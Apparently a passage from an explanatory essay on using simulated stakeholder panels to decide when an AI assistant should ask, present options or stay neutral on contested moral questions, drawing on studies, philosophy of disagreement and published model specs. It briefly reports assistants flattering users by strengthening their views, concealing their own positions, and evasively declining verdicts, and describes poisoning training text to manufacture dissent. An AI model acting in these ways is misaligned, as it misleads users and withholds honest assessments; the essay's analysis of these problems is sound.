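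In 45% of task replies, the model followed one persona and dropped the other. It offered a compromise in 30%, but about a third of those compromises leaned towards one side. When the personas were a buyer and a seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer. An assistant that lays out two positions could introduce the same kind of bias, so developers need to check whether replies that look balanced favour one side.

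The wording of the prompt made a large difference. The models more often gave separate answers when it described two separate people, and more often took one side when it blended the traits without naming the people. A developer could therefore pass the panel's positions to the assistant separately instead of summarising them in one paragraph. Lee and colleagues caution that such changes can alter how a reply looks without removing its bias. A safer design would have a program compare the score with the threshold and require a particular form of reply, so that disclosure isn't left to the model.

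Assistants also hide their own positions on contested questions. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan and Fore (2026) put 220 such questions to six models. On public policy, three models adopted and strengthened the user's view, one overrode it, and two declined to reach a verdict. Across the study, in 85% of replies that argued against the user's stated position, the model never mentioned that it had a position of its own.

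A panel could make the first three models less likely to flatter the user. The two that already decline to reach a verdict may instead need a signal that a question is settled and deserves a direct answer.

### Has anyone tested the whole procedure on value questions?

No published study appears to have tested how well an assistant can use disagreement among simulated people to decide whether to ask, offer options or stay neutral. In a full test, simulated stakeholders would answer value questions, the assistant would defer when their disagreement passed a threshold, and researchers would check its decisions against real disagreement or the effect on users. The experiments on clarification and abstention can score results against correct answers, which a question like assisted dying lacks.

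*OMIT the Action* comes closest. It uses moral scenarios in two versions that reverse what happens if the person does nothing. In one, a friend is waiting for permission to put down a badly injured deer. In the other, the friend will do it unless someone objects. A model that says no in both versions is choosing opposite outcomes for the deer, so it is avoiding action.

The paper's five philosophical personas answered both versions of 657 scenarios. The researchers kept the 218 in which at least one persona consistently favoured an outcome and another consistently opposed it. Eight models without personas chose inaction in both versions of these scenarios 30% of the time, compared with 12% for an equal number of scenarios not selected this way. The difference appeared in every model.

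The panel therefore found questions on which a model's verdict is more likely to depend on the wording, which is a good reason for an assistant to be cautious. The study did not use the disagreement to make an assistant defer, and the results do not show that the selected scenarios divide real people. Its filter would still be useful in an ordinary panel, where a designer could ask each simulated stakeholder a question in two opposite forms and discard any vote that changed with the wording.

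Other systems help users with moral and political disagreement but don't use it to decide when to ask, offer options or stay neutral. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype that summarises a user's values and creates a simulated opponent with different ones. The opponent gives reasons, asks questions and tries to find out whether the two sides disagree about facts or about which moral commitments matter most. This could be a helpful way to defer on assisted dying, but the assistant would first have to recognise that it should defer.

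*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses a flowchart based on interviews with senior experts instead of simulated people. The flowchart sorts prompts by type and applies a different standard of neutrality to each. It assesses finished replies, but a developer could also use the sorting step before the assistant answers. This would take less computation than simulating a panel and be easier to inspect, so a panel should have to perform better to justify its use.

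### What do panels and questions cost?

Methods that vary a model's answers typically collect ten, then make one or two more calls to interpret them. A panel can need many more calls, because measuring how firmly each simulated person holds a view takes repeated calls. Running them at the same time limits the delay but not the expense. According to *Opinion Fuzzing*, such methods also need complex workflows that are tedious to build and tune.

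Shorter answers would save money. In the experiments with Belief-Augmented Generation, asking for brevity made answers up to ten times shorter without much loss of accuracy. But the short answers often omitted details that showed how the model had interpreted the question. A panel of simulated people would have the same problem if its short answers left out their reasons.

In the example of 100 questions, suppose a needless deferral counts as a loss of 1. If a one-sided answer is four times as bad, following the flag lowers the total loss from 40 to 39, so the panel is worth running only if each use adds a loss of less than 0.01. If a one-sided answer is ten times as bad, the total loss is 90 under the best policy without a panel and 57 when following the flag, so the limit rises to 0.33 per use.

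The panel would raise fewer false flags if the assistant looked up factual questions first. Suppose this settles 50 of the 90 uncontested questions without removing any contested ones. The panel then runs on the remaining 50 questions and raises 7 correct flags and 12 false ones, so 37% of its flags are right instead of 21%. With one-sided answers weighted at 4, the weighted error total falls from 39 to 24. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the panel may raise false flags most often on the questions that remain.

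Asking the user has a less obvious drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock or choosing a flat. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before it replied. Each person saw three replies, two of which broke a stated requirement. For example, one reply recommended an option that took two weeks, although the lock had to be installed within one.

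| Result | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People were more satisfied after answering questions, but they checked the replies less and accepted more mistakes. Part of the increase in acceptance is reasonable, because those replies matched the preferences they had just given, while the other group received options chosen at random. The match doesn't explain why they accepted 60% of replies with a mistake in a part the questions had covered but 43% of replies with a mistake elsewhere, because the assistant had followed their preferences in both cases.

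A threshold that counts only the user's time underestimates the downsides of asking. Model judges that mark down clarifying questions push developers the other way, toward assistants that ask less. Developers could reduce the risk of asking by having the assistant check its reply against the user's stated requirements after it receives an answer, especially in the part the question was about.

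## Does disagreement among people justify not taking a side?

An assistant could measure public disagreement perfectly and still be wrong to stay neutral. The second claim, that an assistant should defer on questions where people disagree, is about what an assistant ought to do, so surveys alone can't settle it. Teachers face a similar problem, which philosophers of education have long argued about. They need a way to decide which issues to teach as settled and which to present as controversial, setting out the main positions without endorsing any.

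### Three criteria for a controversial issue

Under the behavioural criterion, an issue is controversial if enough people disagree about it. R. F. Dearden (1981), in *Controversial Issues and the Curriculum*, objected that people could then make anything controversial by denying it, however little they knew. He preferred an epistemic criterion, under which an issue is controversial if people can hold opposing views on it without going against reason. This can happen, for example, when evidence is missing or when people agree on which considerations matter but weigh them differently.

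Michael Hand (2008) defends Dearden's criterion in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* He thinks education should above all make students able and willing to think rationally, and that a teacher who presents a settled question as open misleads them about which view the reasons support. In a 2007 article, Hand applied the criterion to homosexuality. He found no sound argument that gay relationships are wrong and concluded that schools should teach that they are morally acceptable, even though many people thought otherwise.

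The political criterion counts a moral question as settled when the basic values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights and freedom of belief, imply an answer, and as controversial when they don't. Its appeal is that citizens who disagree about much else can still share those values, so nobody has to trust an official's moral reasoning. Hand rejects it because reason might settle a moral question that those values leave open.

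Unless its designer changes the procedure, a panel of simulated people applies the behavioural criterion, which treats a question as controversial if people disagree about it. The disagreement score depends only on the votes, so it would be the same even if every reason behind them were absurd.

The designer could get closer to the epistemic criterion by also asking each simulated person whether someone informed and reasonable could hold the opposite view. Suppose a panel splits six to four on assisted dying, but nine of the ten accept that the other side is reasonable. On vaccines it splits seven to three, and the seven say that no informed person could reasonably disagree. The extra question distinguishes these two cases, which have similar votes. But the answers are still only opinions, and a panel can be as wrong about which views are reasonable as about the original question, so someone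 also has to examine the reasons and the evidence.

### Vaccines, assisted dying and a consensus that was wrong

| Question | Behavioural criterion | Epistemic criterion | Political criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? | Controversial | Settled: no | Does not apply to a factual question |
| Should assisted dying be legal? | Controversial | Probably controversial, apart from its factual parts | Controversial, because public values support both sides |
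| Should interracial marriage be legal? (United States, 1958) | Settled: no | Settled: yes | Settled: yes, if equal rights include marriage |

The behavioural criterion wrongly treats the link between vaccines and autism as controversial, because a third of American adults believe in it or are unsure. Whether the state should make vaccination compulsory is a separate question, which does involve a conflict between liberty and public health. An assistant can say plainly that vaccines don't cause autism and still set out both sides of the debate over compulsory vaccination.

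The case for neutrality is strongest on assisted dying. People disagree about some of the facts, such as whether relatives pressure patients, but mostly about how to weigh a dying person's freedom against the protection of vulnerable people. Some philosophers think one side's argument is decisive, so people can also disagree about whether the question meets the epistemic criterion.

In the marriage example, nearly everyone at first agreed on the wrong answer. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (McCarthy, 2021) reports that only 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958. If we count everyone else as opposed, the entropy was low in both 1958 (0.24 bits) and 2021 (0.33 bits). It was close to its maximum of 1 bit around 1991, when supporters first outnumbered opponents. An assistant that followed a panel that perfectly matched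 public opinion would have answered "no" in 1958, stayed neutral in 1991 and answered "yes" in 2021, although the arguments about equal rights were the same throughout.

Asking the people affected would have helped, because separate results for each group would have shown a conflict that was hard to see in the national figure. In 1968, 56% of Black adults approved, compared with 17% of white adults.

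Most educated people in 1958 would have applied the epistemic criterion badly, because they thought reason was on their side. But it does at least direct attention to their reasons. In 1965, a Virginia judge upheld the conviction of Richard and Mildred Loving for marrying, arguing that God had placed the races on separate continents. A poll would count him as one more vote against interracial marriage, while anyone applying the epistemic criterion has to ask whether his argument is any good. Two years later, the US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban, partly on grounds of equal protection, which is close to the political criterion.

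A language model learns from what people have written, so it may reproduce the blind spots of their time. Low disagreement in a simulated panel is therefore weak evidence that a moral question is settled, especially if the people who would object wrote little of the training text.

### Should disagreement lower an assistant's confidence?

Defenders of the panel have another argument, which doesn't depend on any theory of teaching. A competent person's disagreement is evidence that you may have made a mistake. In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, David Christensen (2007) imagines two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. They have equally good records at this kind of sum, so each should become much less confident on hearing the other's answer.

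Adam Elga (2007) turns this into a general rule in *Reflection and Disagreement*. After finding out about a disagreement, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have expected to be, before thinking the question through, if told that the two of you would disagree. For a yes-or-no question, let a be your accuracy and b the other person's. If your errors are independent, the chance that you are the one who is right is

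a(1 − b) / [a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)]

If you and someone who disagrees with you are each right 90% of the time, you should be 50% confident in your answer. If the other person is right only 60% of the time, you can remain 86% confident. If they are right 99% of the time, your confidence should fall to 8%. How confident you should be depends on how reliable the dissenters are, which a count of votes doesn't measure.

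Thomas Kelly argues in *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) that giving both views equal weight neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence makes a claim 20% likely. One person reads it correctly and says 20%, while an equally able person misreads it and says 80%. If they give each other's views equal weight, both end up at 50%, and the original evidence no longer affects what either should believe. Kelly thinks that the disagreement matters, but that the person who read the evidence correctly has better grounds for their view and may not need to change it as much.

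Christensen and Elga can answer that the person who misread the evidence also feels sure of having read it correctly, so telling both people to trust the evidence won't help either discover who made the mistake. This is a serious problem for an assistant because a language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. The assistant therefore has good reason to check its answer against outside sources, which can improve on a compromise between the two positions.

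The two camps should reach the same conclusion on vaccines, because people who believe in the link are not generally as reliable on the subject as the researchers who have tested it. Christensen makes a similar allowance for obvious errors. If one friend says a single share of the bill is $450, more than the whole table owes, the other can dismiss the answer.

Moral questions are harder. Elga considers two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many related moral and factual matters. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of those matters, she has no reason to regard Beth as equally reliable on abortion, so Elga's rule doesn't require her to give way. The same may be true of assisted dying, where people's views often depend on what they think about suffering, religion, medicine and the state.

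Even when disagreement should lower an assistant's confidence, it doesn't follow that the assistant should keep quiet, because peer disagreement is an argument about what to believe, not what to say. An assistant that is 70% sure can say so and explain why. One that is quite sure might still have reason not to volunteer its view, such as respect for the user's right to decide.

### Does simulated dissent count as evidence?

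In an earlier paper, *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly pointed out that whether anyone disagrees can be an accident. A tyrant might have killed everyone who held one of the views, but that would not make their arguments any weaker. If possible dissenters matter as much as real ones, we could find dissenters for almost any belief. If they matter less, it is hard to see why real ones should matter so much.

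Christensen argues that from a real disagreement, we learn something about how a reliable person responds to the evidence. Before it, we knew only that someone could in principle disagree, not that a competent person would. On this account, simulated disagreement counts only to the extent that it predicts what real, competent people think.

A little probability makes the point more precise:

New odds that a question is contested = old odds × P(panel dissents | contested) / P(panel dissents | not contested)

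Suppose 10 of every 100 questions are contested. If the panel includes a persona assigned to object, it dissents on all 100, so its dissent leaves the probability that a question is contested at 10%. If a panel without that persona dissents on 80% of contested questions and 20% of the others, it dissents on 8 contested questions and 18 others. A question on which it dissents then has about a 31% probability of being contested (8 of 26). The developer can learn a panel's dissent rates on contested and uncontested questions only by comparing the panel with real people.

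Extra simulated people add little if they all share the same model's errors. When every pair of n votes has the same correlation ρ, the votes are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Upravitelev and colleagues found correlations of 0.39 to 0.46 between their 31 personas. At those levels, the panel provides as much information as two to two and a half independent judges, and adding more personas would never raise that figure above 2.6. The correlations may differ on moral questions, but a vote of 20 to 11 in such a panel is clearly weaker evidence than the same vote among 31 people who had considered the question separately.

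Simulated people can still raise useful arguments. If a simulated palliative care nurse says that a proposed law doesn't specify who checks for family pressure, the assistant can read the law to see whether that is true. An objection's merit depends on its content, not on its source or on how many panelists share it, so one sound objection could justify a more careful reply even if the rest of the panel disagreed.

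### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

In their published descriptions of how they want their models to behave, the two companies both reject the idea that disagreement alone is a reason for neutrality.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, which include honesty and faithfulness to human intent. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from OpenAI, explains that models need judgement in situations that their instructions don't cover. Objectivity remains a strong default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they would like to hear. That would rule out simulating people like the user to find the most welcome answer. In *OpenAI rewrites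 its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) says more simply that the model can take a side when asked.

In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults. By October 2025, the company's approved examples included one in which a user says that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, and the model is supposed to argue for taxes.

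In that version, OpenAI (2025) used euthanasia as its example of a moral question on which the model should describe laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. It made an exception for fundamental human rights, so the model should say that slavery and genocide are wrong. It also warned against false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists, so the model should just say yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

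All three criteria appear in these rules. The model was to emphasise the best-supported scientific position on factual questions, which is an epistemic criterion, and the exception for human rights is a political one. On topics with several perspectives, it was to give each one attention in proportion to both its acceptance and its evidence. Acceptance is a behavioural criterion, and the rule doesn't cover cases where acceptance and evidence conflict, as they do on vaccines. Evidence would presumably take priority there under the rules for factual questions. On a moral question like marriage in 1958, the answer would depend on whether the model recognised a human right that most people at the time did not.

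*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a response to the 2024 version, argues that this kind of rule lets popular opinion decide what deserves attention and even what is true. It recommends teaching models to reason well about morality and politics and to distinguish sharply between facts and values. The criticism is fair when applied to the word "acceptance", but less fair when applied to the later rules as a whole.

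Anthropic published its equivalent, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. Anthropic compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant who serves people across deep political divides. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions and not volunteer its opinions on divisive issues. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, as with the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it. Anthropic also considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

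Anthropic's rule is close to the epistemic criterion, and it shows why a panel score could be only one input. The score might show that people disagree, but Claude would still have to judge whether they are informed and reasonable, and why they disagree.

The companies also give similar guidance on clarifying questions, which both tie to doubt about what the user means. Anthropic wants Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new OpenAI guidance is to cover all the likely readings of an ambiguous question where possible and seek clarification as needed.

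OpenAI also warns against a model that privately decides what someone really wants. The model may help users reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of their eventual view as a decision they have already made. The warning concerns individual users, but it applies equally to a simulated panel, because a simulated patient's vote is a prediction about real patients who have not been consulted.

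OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record another relevant change, an August 2026 update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. If a user asked which vaccine ingredient causes autism, a panel could split evenly between ingredients. A balanced account of those ingredients would still be badly misleading, because vaccines don't cause autism.

Written policies don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. In *SpecEval*, a 2025 audit of 16 models, GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on following OpenAI's rules but scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% on Anthropic's rules. Both models are now old, but OpenAI admits that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases, where an assistant would most need guidance.

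### The case for neutrality

People have an interest in forming their own opinions, particularly about how to live or vote. An assistant that leads with a verdict on assisted dying may discourage users from thinking it through. OpenAI gave this reason in 2025, describing forming opinions as a core part of human autonomy.

Scale makes the concern more pressing. A teacher who persuades one student in a hundred to change sides affects hardly anyone, but an assistant that does the same with 10 million users moves 100,000 people in the same direction. They would also share the same errors, because a mistake in one widely used model reaches everyone who asks.

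*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) shows that this influence doesn't require open argument. In the experiment, 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some of them with an assistant configured to favour one side. Those people argued for that side more often in their posts, and their opinions in a later survey also leaned that way. The assistant used GPT-3, so a current model might have a stronger effect.

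Whether an assistant takes sides can also affect who holds power. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) opposes concentrating control of AI among a few people. An assistant that promoted its developer's moral views would be a clear example of this.

Critics can reply that neutrality doesn't remove this power. Whoever decides which questions count as contested also decides when the assistant will answer directly, and the positions and arguments chosen for a balanced answer can also influence users. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that refusing to discuss a polarising topic implicitly endorses the status quo. Developers can best respond by publishing their criteria and testing whether their models apply them evenly, so that outsiders can object. A panel might help if its designer published the personas, votes and threshold, since these are easier to inspect than a model's unexplained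 judgement.

### When balance misleads

Journalists have faced the same difficulty. *Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles about global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although climate scientists overwhelmingly held the first view. These articles correctly reported that some people disagreed, but they misled readers about how divided the evidence was.

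Dixon and Clarke (2013) tested the effect on the vaccine example in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*. They assigned more than 300 participants to read articles that argued for a link between vaccines and autism, argued against it, argued both sides, or covered an unrelated subject. Readers of the two-sided article were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism. They were also more likely to think that experts were divided, and this belief appeared to explain much of their uncertainty.

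An assistant might try to prevent this by also saying how many experts take each side, for example that nearly all of them reject the link, but this may not be enough. In *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (Koehler, 2016), all participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were less able to tell issues with a strong expert consensus from those without one.

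It is natural to present a panel's results with one quotation from each camp, but this can mislead readers because two vivid quotations can have more influence than a stated ratio of nine to one. The results in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) are somewhat encouraging, since a clear statement of the scientific consensus reduced the harm that false balance did to readers' beliefs about climate change. The placement and wording of such a statement probably matter, and none of these experiments tested replies from an assistant.

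Neutrality based on head counts also rewards people who manufacture controversy. Tobacco companies spent decades promoting doubt about the harms of smoking because they only needed the question to look open. Someone could try the same tactic on a simulated panel by publishing large amounts of text in the hope that models trained on it would produce more dissenting personas. Under the behavioural criterion, this would succeed once enough simulated people repeated the claim. Under the epistemic criterion, the campaign would also need good evidence, though it might still mislead an assistant that judged the evidence poorly.

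Evasiveness does a different kind of harm. A user who has read both sides of the assisted dying debate and wants to test an argument is not helped by another summary of them. In one of OpenAI's approved examples from 2025, the model settles a debate with an imaginary coin toss when a user insists that it pick a side. This avoids influencing the user but withholds the model's assessment of the arguments, which may be what the user needed.

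Defenders of neutrality aren't committed to any of this. They can say that balance means giving each position the support its evidence and reasons justify, so a fair answer on vaccines is one-sided. This is a good reply, but in making it they give up the second claim in its simple form. The assistant would now be neutral because the reasons are balanced, and public disagreement would at most have prompted it to check them.

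### Could a designer weight the panel by evidence or expertise?

The most promising repair is to give more weight to simulated people who are likely to be right. For a yes-or-no question with independent voters, the best weight for a person with accuracy a is

ln[a / (1 − a)]

Someone who is right 99% of the time gets a weight of 4.6, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one such expert would outvote eleven such laypeople. A panel with one epidemiologist and nine worried parents would give the correct answer about vaccines even if all nine parents were wrong.

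Since the same model simulates the epidemiologist and the parents, the weight given to each persona should depend on how often it has been right in tests, not on the job title in its prompt. But if the developer has good evidence on the subject, the assistant doesn't need the panel.

Weights of this kind also have no clear meaning on questions of value. A bioethicist knows the arguments about assisted dying better than most people and can spot a bad one, but nobody can calculate how often bioethicists are right about whether assisted dying should be legal.

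An assistant also has options between giving a verdict and staying silent. In *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), Warnick and Smith recommend what they call soft-directive teaching, in which a teacher shares a view, gives the reasons and invites students to challenge it. On assisted dying, an assistant could set out the positions first and offer its own tentative assessment only if the user asked. The objection from scale still applies, because even a tentative opinion can sway many people if it is repeated to millions. The objection is weaker when the user has asked for the opinion and the same reply includes the best argument against it.
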